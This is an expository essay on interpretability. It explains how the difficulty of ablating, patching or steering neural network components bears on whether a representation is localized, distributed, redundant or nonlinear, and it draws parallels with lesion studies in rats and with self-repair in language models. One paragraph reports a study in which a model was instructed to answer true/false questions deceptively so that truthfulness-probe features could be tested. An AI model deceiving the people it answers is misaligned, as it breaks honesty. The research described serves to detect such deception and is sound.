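# Using intervention difficulty as evidence about how a representation is encoded

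## Networks, interventions and kinds of encoding

An intervention on a neural network is a deliberate change to the numbers the network computes while it processes an input. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks produce their outputs, switch a part off, overwrite it or shift its values in some direction, then check whether the output changes. Some behaviors change after a small edit in one place, while others persist even when whole parts are removed. The first kind may rely on information stored in one place, and the second on information stored in many. Whether this inference is sound depends on what it means for a network to store information and on what each intervention does to the network.

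The approach is fairly recent. In 1986 researchers could still inspect every weight of a network by hand. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) date the first signs of the current wave of intervention work to 2017 and 2018, and its wider popularity to 2020.

### Activations, layers and directions

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights learned in training, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting numbers are activations, though "activation" (or "state") usually means the vector of all these numbers at one layer for one input. A single entry in the vector is a unit, or neuron.

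Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, called the residual stream, at each token's position. Each layer reads from this vector and adds to it through attention heads, which move information from one position to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which work on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Pythia-1b, a small open model, has 16 layers with 8 attention heads each, a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, and 8,192 MLP neurons per layer.

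"The keys to the cabinet" should be followed by "are", and "The key to the cabinet" by "is". Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) use this pair to study Pythia models in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. The noun nearest the verb, "cabinet", is the same in both phrases, so the model has to detect whether the subject is singular or plural, carry that information to the end of the phrase and give the matching verb a higher probability.

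Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that the residual stream at "cabinet" had only four entries:

- plural subject: (3, 1, 0, 2)
- singular subject: (0, −2, −3, −1)

The two states differ by 3 in every entry, so the whole difference lies along one direction, d = (½, ½, ½, ½), a vector of length 1. Multiplying a state by d entry by entry and adding the products gives the state's position along d, which is 3 for the plural state and −3 for the singular state. If later layers favor "are" when this position is positive and "is" when it is negative, then d carries the subject's number. A subspace is the set of all vectors made by scaling and adding some chosen directions. One direction gives a line, and two independent directions give a plane.

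### Kinds of encoding

The toy network stores number along one direction spread over many units. Setting the first entry of the plural state to zero lowers the reading from 3 to 1.5, which still yields "are". Removing the direction by subtracting 3d leaves (1.5, −0.5, −1.5, 0.5). Removing the direction from the singular state leaves the same vector, so the two sentences can no longer be told apart. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the general form of this idea, the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts form linear subspaces of a model's activations.

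A simpler possibility is that a single neuron encodes the property, with high activation for plural subjects and low activation for singular ones. The classic example from neuroscience is the hypothetical "grandmother cell", which would fire only at the thought of one's grandmother. Millière and Buckner report in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that researchers have largely abandoned this idea because individual neurons often respond to several unrelated properties. Individual neurons can still matter, however. Yao and colleagues traced most of the agreement signal along one route through pythia-1b to just 18 neurons and one attention head.

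Some information takes several directions to encode. Millière and Buckner describe small transformers, trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face), that turn each number into an angle on a circle. Identifying an angle requires both coordinates of its point on the circle, because different angles can share one coordinate. For example, 60 degrees and 300 degrees have the same cosine.

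With redundant copies, by contrast, any one copy is enough. If two attention heads both carry the subject's number to the end of the phrase, removing either one may leave the verb unchanged. Pythia-1b has a mild form of this redundancy, with one main head and a second that Yao and colleagues describe as a weaker channel.

In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart, but switching one on at strength 1 then changes the readings along the other two by −½. This works well when few features are active at the same time, but an edit aimed at one feature will also affect others.

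Finally, a code can be nonlinear. Suppose two units have values (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for plural subjects and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for singular ones. The product of the two values is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, so together the units encode grammatical number. But no direction encodes it, because both groups have the same average, (0, 0), and so no weighted sum of the units can separate them.

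It can be hard to tell whether a real code is of this last kind. Millière and Buckner describe a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. The first team to study it recovered the board with nonlinear classifiers and took the code to be nonlinear. A second team studied the same network but classified each piece by whether it belonged to the player about to move, instead of by color, and found that a linear readout was enough. Whether "mine" means black depends on whose turn it is, so color combines two facts, much as the two-unit example does.

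### Four kinds of intervention

Ablation removes the contribution of a component or a direction by setting it to zero, its average or another neutral value. In the agreement example, a researcher might replace one head's output on "The keys to the cabinet" with its average over many sentences and measure how much the preference for "are" shrinks.

Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, copies all or part of a state from a run on one input into a run on another. The researcher saves the states from "The keys to the cabinet", runs "The key to the cabinet", and inserts a saved value partway through. If the model now ranks "are" above "is", the copied part contained enough information to determine the verb. In the toy network, copying only the first entry into the singular state gives (3, −2, −3, −1), with a reading of −1.5, and the verb stays "is".

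Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) found an attention head in Google's Gemma 2B model that writes the subject's grammatical number along one direction. Adding that direction to the head's output turned singular verbs plural, and subtracting it did the reverse. They found the direction in English sentences, but it had the same effect in Spanish ones.

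Causal abstraction is the claim that a simpler causal model describes a network's whole mechanism. In the model used here, the subject noun sets a variable called NUMBER, and NUMBER sets the verb. Researchers test the claim by pairing NUMBER with some part of the network, making matching changes to both, and measuring how often the outputs agree. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, call this rate the interchange intervention accuracy.

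### Readable information and used information

Before interventions became common, the standard tool was the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. If a probe can tell singular from plural subjects, that information can be read from the activations. But a probe can also score well by memorizing which words carry which label. Researchers guard against this with control tasks, in which they assign labels to words at random and see whether the probe does just as well.

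Even a good probe does not establish that the network uses the information the probe decodes. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not use the word.

Within one network, a probe can read information accurately where the network doesn't use it and poorly where it does. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count squares and rectangles, then compared probes with patching at each layer. In the final layers, a probe could read the count with over 90 percent accuracy from the image patches containing objects, but patching them no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly on those same patches, but copying one from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from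 1 to 2. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention has stopped collecting information from the object patches by the final layers, so the count there would be accurate but unused.

The middle-layer result is harder to interpret. The probes were linear and were applied to one patch at a time, so a poor score is compatible with a nonlinear code or with a count spread over several patches. The patches also didn't carry a dependable count, because in some images with three or four objects, patching raised the answer but never restored the right total.

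In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features that align with a truthfulness probe also affect the model's answers. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned set. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Two features appeared in the top 16 of both rankings. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 percent of answers with 16 features and 27 percent with 54. Ablating features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped about 6 percent, and ablating random features flipped 1 percent.

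Part of that gap is expected, since one group was chosen for its influence on the answer. A feature can also line up closely with a probe but be barely active, so that removing it removes almost nothing. When Tiwari and colleagues also took activity into account, the features they picked using the probe flipped 17.6 percent of answers. So the probe helped find what the model uses, but its weights alone were a poor guide.

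### When a state counts as a representation

Machine learning researchers often call any internal state a "representation", but philosophers use stricter criteria. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding draws on the philosophy of cognitive science for three conditions that activations must meet to represent a property: the activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

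Carrying information has an exact meaning. The mutual information between a state R and a property Z is

I(R, Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | R),

where H(Z) measures the uncertainty about Z and H(Z | R) the uncertainty left once R is known. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, H(Z) is one bit. A state that settles the matter carries the full bit, and an unrelated state carries none. Anything above zero meets the condition, which makes it very easy to meet. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that a map of Toronto also carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it. The map represents the streets because someone navigates by it, and no part of the navigating has to do with ink.

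Interventions test whether a network uses the information a state is thought to encode. Breaking a behavior is weak evidence of use, because damage can ruin an output for many reasons. Stronger evidence comes from changing the state and finding that the behavior shifts as the state's supposed content predicts, as when inserting a state from a plural sentence makes the network produce a plural verb.

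Misrepresentation matters to Harding because it lets us use a representation to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. A model that continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are" may have marked a singular subject as plural. (The errors Yao and colleagues found in the fully trained pythia-1b were of this type, with a distracting noun of the opposite number.) But if nearby plural nouns can also cause the "plural" state, we need a reason to say that it means "plural subject" rather than "plural subject or plural noun nearby". This is Fodor's disjunction problem, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) treats as one that any theory of representation must address.

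Yetman drops the third condition because accuracy alone explains neither success nor failure. A driver who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, and one whose map is right only about the highways will do fine on the highways. The objection seems fair, but it concerns what a representation explains. It doesn't affect the test for whether a representation is used, which is to change the state and see whether the behavior changes accordingly.

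Studies of subject-verb agreement show how much the result of an intervention can depend on how researchers run it. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) measured the effect of each attention head in GPT-2 and found no single head strongly implicated. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) searched GPT-2 for circuits, meaning sets of components that work together, and found none whose ablation hurt agreement much. The paper suggests that several circuits might be redundantly computing whether the subject is singular or plural. In pythia-1b, by contrast, replacing the outputs of 18 neurons and one attention head with their averages removed 78 percent of the model's preference for the right verb.

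GPT-2 may keep more copies, but the studies used different methods as well as different models. The 2021 work measured heads one by one, while Yao and colleagues ablated a hand-refined set all together. Testing parts one at a time can miss two that each make up for the loss of the other. A behavior may therefore be hard to break because the network stores its information differently, or because the researchers used the wrong method.

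## What the cost of an intervention can say about encoding

Calling a behavior hard to break means little until we know what counts as breaking it and which tools the researcher could use. The intervention cost of a behavior is the size of the smallest permitted change that alters the behavior enough without disturbing too much else. In symbols,

C = min size(i), over all i in F with effect(i) ≥ τ and damage(i) ≤ λ.

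F is the family of permitted interventions, such as "zero any set of attention heads". The size measure might be the number of components, the number of directions or the length of an added vector. The threshold τ is how far the behavior must move, and λ is the most that other behaviors may move. The researcher chooses all four, and each choice can change the cost.

In the toy agreement network, each entry copied from the plural state into the singular one raises the reading that decides the verb by 1.5. The reading starts at −3, so copying three entries changes the verb. Copying the position along the direction d changes it in one step. The same code can therefore require intervening on three entries or on one direction. A researcher who may set an entry to any value, not just a copied one, needs to change only one entry, because raising the first from 0 to 7 gives a reading of 0.5.

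The family of allowed interventions matters in real models too. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) compares edits confined to one layer with edits spread over many, averaging results across 12 tasks. Edits within one layer worked with 64 or more neurons, but with fewer, accuracy was much better when the neurons could come from different layers. A researcher who searches only one layer may therefore need more neurons than one who can choose from the whole model.

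*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold. It measures the size of the smallest set of components whose patching makes the output follow the donor input (the one that supplies the copied values) more than a fixed share of the time. He, Wu and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. Between two checkpoints of one network, the number of units needed at a threshold of 90 percent fell from four to three because the best three-unit set had just passed 90 percent. The network's accuracy had hardly changed.

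He and colleagues set no limit on side effects in this count, but other questions require one. Without a limit, a researcher could overwrite the network's final state and produce any output, regardless of how the network stored the information. But when features are in superposition, too strict a limit λ would exclude the edit that matches the code, because that edit also disturbs other features.

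### What each encoding would lead us to expect

The table gives the costs to expect if the researcher knows where to look.

| Encoding | Components | Directions to remove | Length of a fixed steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | One | One | Enough to push that unit past its cutoff |
| One direction across many units | Many, each with a small effect | One | Short along that direction, longer if confined to a few units |
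| Several directions | Few or many, depending on how the directions line up with the units | As many as the code uses | Enough to swamp the original value |
| Redundant copies | All of them to erase, enough to outvote the rest to flip | One if the copies share a state and always agree, otherwise up to one each | Grows with the number of copies |
| Superposition | Often many, shared with other features | One, with side effects | Short, with side effects that grow with length |
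| Nonlinear code | Sometimes few to erase and more to flip | Sometimes one, which class averages may not reveal | May work only by creating unnatural states |

One direction is a possible answer in five of the six rows, so finding that one direction is enough rules out only one row. A high component count is also ambiguous. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) distinguishes distributed coding, in which different groups of units may carry different pieces of the information, from shared encoding, in which separate blocks carry the same information. In both cases, the information can survive the loss of one component. Removing all but one block is a better test, because the remaining block could be enough only if it held a full copy.

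Another problem with vector length is that it depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying a unit's values by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten doesn't change what the network computes, but a steering vector along that unit then has to be ten times as long to have the same effect. Lengths are only comparable after dividing them by the typical size of the activations.

### The same inference from damaged brains

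Neuroscientists used brain damage to draw conclusions about storage long before artificial neural networks existed. *Theories of Brain Localization from Flourens to Lashley* credits Flourens with proposing, in 1824, the first experimentally based theory that all parts of the cerebral hemispheres serve the same functions. On this view, an animal could recover those functions if it had not lost too much tissue.

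A century later, the psychologist Karl Lashley quantified the idea in *The relation of learning and retention to the extent of cerebral lesions*. He trained 23 rats to tell a lit alley from a dark one, then destroyed between 1.5 and 31.6 percent of each rat's cortex, somewhere in the rear third. A week later, he counted the errors each rat made while relearning the task. The rank correlation between lesion size and errors was 0.864, and the location of the lesion within that region made no difference. Fourteen other rats had their lesions before any training. They learned about as fast as normal rats, and the correlation was 0.084, so the tissue was important for retaining the habit but hardly mattered for learning it.

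The correlation's implications for storage are less clear. Lashley had earlier assumed that the brain holds duplicate pathways scattered evenly through the region. Lashley (1926), in *Studies of cerebral function in learning*, preferred "mass action", in which the parts of a region reinforce one another, but conceded that the data do not show how the effect arises. If any single copy were enough, damage should have no effect until it destroys the last copy, but the rats got steadily worse as damage increased. However, copies that add their strengths would also produce a steady decline. Lashley and Wiley, in *Studies of cerebral function in learning*, also describe some abilities that do not decline steadily but depend on a particular area in an all-or-nothing way.

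Lashley's later maze experiments produced a widely quoted threshold of about 15 percent, the smallest share of the cortex that had to be destroyed before rats forgot the maze. Thomas (1970), in *Mass Function and Equipotentiality*, reanalyzed the 1929 data by grouping the animals by lesion size and found a significant loss at 9.7 to 11 percent. All five rats in that group had damage in the same region toward the back of the cortex. Among rats with slightly larger lesions, those with damage there got worse, while those with little or none did not. Each group had only four or five animals, and lesion size did matter, since very small lesions in the region did no harm. But the 15 percent figure came partly from averaging over places that were not equivalent.

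The maze may also have made memory look more spread out than it was. IntroPsych's *How are memories stored* points out that a rat can find its way by several kinds of cue, so a rat that loses one can still use the others. If that explanation is right, the redundancy was in the task, and each memory could have been stored in its own place.

Early connectionists, who modeled the mind with small artificial networks, also ran lesion studies. As Millière and Buckner recount, disabling units at random made performance fall gradually instead of collapsing, which is called graceful degradation. Bullinaria explains why in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*. An output unit adds up contributions from many hidden units, so if each contribution is small compared with the total, it takes many losses to change the answer. In a network with 30 hidden units, many single contributions were larger than the total,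 so losing one could change the output drastically. In a network with 100 hidden units that had learned the same mapping, very few were, so the extra units made the network harder to break.

Robustness also varied between items within one network. Bullinaria trained networks on regular items, which followed a rule, and irregular items, which did not. The items learned first ended up with the largest margins, meaning their outputs were farthest from the point where the answer changes, and they tended to survive the most damage. These were usually the regular items, but irregular items that appeared 20 times as often in training could survive more damage than rare regular ones. All the items passed through the same hidden layer, so the amount of damage an item could survive depended heavily on its margin.

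Double dissociation gave psychologists a stronger argument than lesion size did. If one patient can do task 1 but not task 2, and another can do task 2 but not task 1, the natural conclusion is that the brain has a separate module for each task. In Bullinaria's review, one patient could read 55 percent of abstract words and 36 percent of concrete ones, while another could read 13 percent of abstract words and 67 percent of concrete ones.

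Plaut (1995) reproduced this pattern in a network without separate modules for concrete and abstract words. The network learned 40 words, going from spelling to meaning to sound, with a "clean-up" layer that helped it settle on the right meaning. Cutting connections from the spelling units to the hidden layer mostly hurt abstract words, while cutting connections to the clean-up units mostly hurt concrete ones. Every word used both sets of connections, but, as Bullinaria explains, concrete words had more features of meaning and so relied more on clean-up, while abstract words relied more on the direct route. Bullinaria accepts the result and objects only that the argument over "modules" is largely about what the word means.

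Chance can also produce the pattern. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* reports apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism, and attributes them to the tails of its bell curve of performance. Chater concludes that no general rule lets researchers infer cognitive structure from double dissociations, and that they have to judge each case on its merits.

### One bit stored in three ways

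A small example shows how much the answer can depend on the tool. Suppose a network has to store one bit, s, which is +1 or −1.

- (a) One unit holds s.
- (b) Three units each hold s, and later layers read the sign of their sum.
- (c) Two units each hold +1 or −1, each value equally likely and independent of the other, and s is their product.

| Intervention | (a) One unit | (b) Three copies | (c) Product |
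|---|---|---|---|
| Units to zero to destroy s | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Units to patch to flip s reliably | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Directions to remove to destroy s | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Length a fixed vector must exceed to turn s = +1 into −1 | 1 | 1.73 | 1.41 |

Zeroing two of the three copies leaves the third to decide the sign, so all three have to go. Patching from a run with the opposite bit takes only two, because two flipped copies outvote the one that remains. In the product code, zeroing either unit makes the product zero. But patching one unit from a random run with the opposite bit flips s only half the time, since the new value is equally likely to match the old one. Patching both always works. (A researcher who could pick the donor run would need only one unit here too, by choosing a run in which that unit has the opposite value.)

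Removing one direction can destroy the bit in all three codes. In (b), that direction is (1, 1, 1), along which the copies vary together. In (c), removing the axis of either unit works, but removing the diagonal (1, 1) does not, because it turns the state (1, 1) into (0, 0) but leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so s = −1 could still be read.

A common way to build a steering vector is to subtract the average state of one class from the average state of the other. In the product code (c), the two averages are equal, so this method gives a vector of zeros, and scaling it has no effect. Yet adding (−2, 2) changes the bit to −1, because it turns (1, 1) into (−1, 3) and (−1, −1) into (−3, 1), and both products are −3. Neither new state could come from an ordinary input, so the edit's success is little evidence of how the network normally changes the bit. A shorter vector along the same line also works,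 as long as it is longer than √2, or about 1.41.

Which code is most robust depends on the intervention. The copies are much harder to break than the product by zeroing, but the two are equally hard to break by patching. All three codes are equally hard to break by removing directions.

### When a cost favors one encoding over another

A cost counts as evidence for an encoding only if rival encodings make that cost less likely. The likelihood ratio measures by how much:

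P(observed cost | encoding 1) / P(observed cost | encoding 2).

A ratio of 1 means the experiment did nothing to separate the two, however dramatic its effect on the network.

Suppose we know the bit is in one of the three codes, but not which. Zeroing one unit destroys it, which rules out the copies. This result was certain under both (a) and (c), so the likelihood ratio between those two is 1. We then find that patching one unit doesn't reliably flip the bit, which rules out (a). Neither result identifies the code on its own, but together they leave only the product. Removing a direction wouldn't have helped distinguish the codes, since removing one is enough to destroy the bit in all three.

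Evidence can also build up over repeated trials. If patching one unit flips the bit five times in a row, with fresh inputs each time, the ratio in favor of (a) over (c) is 32, because (c) would produce that result with probability (½)⁵. He et al. use a stricter version of this test for claims about circuits. They accept a claim only when the data are at least 1/α times as likely under an average over all possible mechanisms as under the best-fitting mechanism that would make the claim false, where α is the tolerated error rate. A 5 percent error rate therefore requires a ratio of 20. With equal weights on the three codes, five flips in a row give a ratio of 11 and six give about 22, so (a) passes only after the sixth.

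In a real network, the possible encodings aren't limited to three known candidates. The test used by He and colleagues protects against false claims that at most three heads are enough, but a circuit that passes could still hold three copies, three pieces or something like a product. Inferring the encoding from the number of heads is a second step, with its own alternative explanations. One is self-repair, in which later components make up for the loss of an ablated one, so that a single copy looks like several.

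Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, similarly argue that one intervention effect can fit several accounts of what a component does, so researchers should choose interventions for which those accounts predict different results. Their example is a 2016 experiment by Li and colleagues on mice that had to remember a planned movement during a short delay. The activity that held the plan might have depended on one side of the brain, on both sides together, or on either side as a backup for the other. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but quickly recovered. When they silenced both, activity did not recover before the delay ended. The first result alone could have meant that each side restores itself, but the second makes that unlikely and favors two partly redundant sides, each able to restore the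 other.

### Why success and failure are not symmetrical

One successful edit of size k proves that the cost, meaning the size of the smallest edit that works, is at most k. A failed search for a smaller edit doesn't establish a lower bound, because one may exist among the edits nobody tried. Bullinaria makes the same point about double dissociations, noting that finding one in a network without modules would show that they don't require modules, whereas failing to find one is always less conclusive.

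Even the upper bound requires a reliable measurement. He and colleagues tested the usual practice of scoring many candidate sets of heads on a batch of prompts and reporting any that pass. When the best set fell half a percentage point short of the threshold, a batch of 100 prompts produced a false pass 38 percent of the time, and a batch of 2,000 did so 16 percent of the time.

A lower bound takes far more work because it requires ruling out every smaller set. In GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads and so 10,296 pairs of heads, He and colleagues found that no single head or pair was enough, at a 90 percent threshold, to carry the model's answer on a task of choosing between two names. Three heads were enough. In seven newer models, confirming that some small set worked took between 32 and 45,000 interventions per claim, while ruling out every pair of heads took between 100,000 and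 300,000. For larger sets, there are soon too many to check, and there are infinitely many candidate directions and steering vectors, so a lower bound needs a mathematical argument instead of a check of every candidate.

A failed search can still be evidence that no small edit exists, provided the search would probably have found one if it did. For the product code, a search limited to differences between class averages is certain to fail, so its failure is not evidence about whether a small edit exists.

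In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct prompts with five worked examples of a task, such as turning "cat" into "CAT". They then replaced the state at one position with an average taken from prompts for a different task. They tried this at two positions in each of the model's 28 layers, and the model never switched tasks. When they replaced the states of all the example tokens at layer 8, it switched up to 96 percent of the time for one pair of tasks. They draw the strong conclusion that the model's encoding of the task is "fundamentally distributed".

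The failure is evidence against either of those positions holding the task for the whole prompt, but it doesn't distinguish a distributed code from five localized ones. The prompt demonstrates the task five times, so a model that stored each demonstration in a single place would still have four intact after the patch. The redundancy may be in the task, as it may have been with the rats' maze cues. Patching single positions in prompts with only one example would be a better test.

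Successful patches were also rarer than the 96 percent suggests. Across all 56 pairs of tasks, replacing the output tokens of every example switched the task 16.7 percent of the time on average, and 40 of the pairs were below 10 percent. Cheng and Zhang attribute this to mismatched output formats. Adding a period to the capitalized word was enough to stop the transfer. That explanation is plausible, but it means a patch can fail for reasons unrelated to how widely the model spreads the task information. Failure at one position therefore doesn't show that the task is stored across many. If it did, failure at all of them would show that the examples don't store the task at all.

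## Ablating components: redundancy and self-repair

Ablation tests a representation by removing information instead of inserting it. If a behavior persists after many removals, the model may hold several copies of the information, the removed parts may have been irrelevant to the behavior, or later layers may have compensated for the damage.

### From single removals to a curve

The researcher first chooses what kind of unit to remove, such as a layer, an attention head, a neuron or an edge (the path that carries one component's output to another). This choice affects how many units a behavior appears to depend on. Each layer of Pythia-1b has eight attention heads, so a behavior that depends on one layer may depend on one to eight heads. The researcher also has to choose a value to replace the removed output, because later layers still take an input from every component.

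Researchers can remove units one at a time, restoring each before removing the next, or cumulatively. Cumulative removal gives a curve of performance against the number of units removed, and its shape depends on the order of removal. Researchers can remove the most important units first to look for a small set whose removal breaks the behavior, or the least important first to measure how much of the network they can remove before the behavior breaks.

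The shape of the curve also depends on what the researcher plots. In the three-copy code described earlier, later layers read the sign of the three units' sum. If the researcher zeroes the units one after another, accuracy stays at 100 percent for the first two, then drops to 50 percent at the third, because the network can only guess when the sum is zero. But the size of the sum falls steadily, from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0, so a gradual decline is no evidence against redundancy. Removing any one unit alone doesn't change accuracy, so a researcher who tested only single removals and measured only accuracy would miss the copies.

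### What to put in the gap

Zero is the simplest replacement value, but it may be far from anything the component normally produces. If a unit's output ranges from 8 to 12, later layers may depend on its constant offset, and zeroing the unit removes that offset along with the information carried by the variation around it. Mean ablation keeps the offset by replacing the unit's output with its average. But the average can also be far from any normal output. If a network stores numbers as points on a circle, the average of all the points is the center, which doesn't represent any number.

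Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the one it computed on another, randomly chosen input, so the component at least takes a value it really produces. One argument for this method is that it can avoid triggering backups. Suppose a network trained with dropout, which zeroes random units, has learned to switch to a backup whenever its main component outputs zero. Zeroing the main component would trigger the backup and make the component look useless. A resampled value wouldn't look like a zeroed output, so the backup would stay off and performance would fall.

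Replacing a component's output with a constant can also shift the model's output in a misleading direction. If inserting the component's average raises the model's numerical predictions, the ablation will seem to help on data where its predictions were too low and hurt where they were too high, even if the component is irrelevant to both kinds of data.

Resampling has the opposite fault, because it inserts wrong information as well as removing what was right. Zeroing two of the three copies leaves accuracy at 100 percent. Resampling two of them from separate random inputs lowers it to 75 percent, because both new values are wrong a quarter of the time and outvote the remaining copy. If both values come from the same random input, they are both wrong half the time, so accuracy falls to 50 percent.

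Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion" and the insertion of misleading information "spoofing". To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's output with the constant that does the least harm:

a* = argmin over a of E[L(M(X, a), M(X))],

where M(X) is the intact model's output on input X, M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them. There is no formula for a*, so they find it by gradient descent, starting from the mean. No replacement that ignores the input can do better on average. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, and its average loss can't be lower than that of the best constant in the mixture.

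Li and Janson compared values for replacing a component's output in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They also tried counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from the component's output on the same sentence with different names. This disturbs little besides the names, so they used it as a reference for ranking the components.

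| Replacement value | Measured effect for the median component, relative to optimal ablation | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9.0 times | 0.590 |
| Mean | 3.0 times | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 5.6 times | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 1.1 times | 1 |
| Optimal | 1 | 0.907 |

The choice of replacement value can therefore make a component seem nine times as important, and it also changes how components rank. In these sentences, most of the effect measured by zero ablation was damage caused by the zero itself.

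Optimal ablation also has a limitation when the aim is to learn how a network normally works. Its definition allows a constant that happens to switch on a backup, and such a constant would score well because it does little harm. The method measures how well the model could do without a component, which may differ from how much the component contributes when it is present.

The replacement value may also change how many removals a behavior seems to require. In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) treated GPT-2 small as a graph of 158 components joined by 11,611 edges, and searched for a few edges whose removal would make the model's output less toxic. They gave each edge a weight between 1 (intact) and 0 (removed), then trained the weights to make the model worse at predicting toxic comments from the forum 4chan, while keeping it good at predicting ordinary text and removing as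 few edges as possible. Because they trained the weights together, the search could find combinations of edges that removing edges one at a time would miss.

With zero ablation, the search removed 12 edges. The average toxicity score of the model's completions fell from about 0.45 to 0.33, and from 0.94 to 0.57 on the prompts that had drawn the most toxic completions. Loss on ordinary text rose only from 4.26 to 4.28, so the edit hadn't just damaged the model overall. With mean ablation, the search removed 84 edges and cut the two toxicity scores to 0.28 and 0.44. That is seven times as many edges, but the two counts aren't directly comparable, because the mean-ablation run also put less weight on the toxic text in training and ended up with a larger effect.

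Cutting 12 of the 11,611 edges reduced toxicity without eliminating it. A small cut can work wherever many routes pass through the same few connections, so this result is better evidence of a bottleneck than of where the model stores anything. Later work has improved on the replacement values that Li and colleagues used. When Li and Janson searched for small sets of edges that could do a task alone, optimal ablation gave smaller sets with lower loss than earlier methods did.

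### Self-repair

Even with a good replacement value, removing a component may change how the rest of the network behaves. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested the natural expectation that removing an important component substantially degrades performance. They cite a 2018 study by Morcos and colleagues for this expectation. Their test used a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played.

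They measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the score of the model's top answer, with every other layer held fixed. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so they could calculate this by converting that output alone into token scores. The total effect is how much the final score changes when they replace the layer's output and let all later layers recompute. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

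The later layers compensated for part of the loss. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while most other attention layers stayed almost the same. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which lowered the top answer's score in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation. These responses were strongest at the middle layers, where they restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

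Researchers had suspected that dropout made models robust to missing components, but this model was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components and so favor robustness.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, asked whether the effect extended beyond factual prompts and whole layers. They resampled individual attention heads in models from several families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, on general text. Their measure is

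self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's score and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head normally adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the 2 percent of tokens where each head normally contributed most. The repair was usually incomplete, and it varied so much that the average is a poor predictor of the repair on any one token. Sometimes it exceeded the original contribution, so the model did better without the head. For some heads with large direct effects, there was no clear relation between how much the head contributed to a token and how much removing it hurt performance.

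### Normalization, erasure and backup heads

Part of the repair comes from plain arithmetic. Before converting the residual stream into scores, the model divides it by a factor S proportional to its length. A helpful head often points the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The new factor S′ is then smaller than S, which scales up everything that remains. For a head in the last layer of a model with no later parts to respond, Rushing and Nanda derive

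Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

Suppose the correct token's score is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and removing it makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The score then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2 percent change in the normalization factor offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss, even though no other component's output has changed.

For one head in Pythia-160M, the normalization factor shrank on 91 percent of the selected tokens after resampling, 99 percent after mean ablation and all of them after zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's score even though the head had been helping. Normalization made up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough because they had to cap extreme ratios to calculate it.

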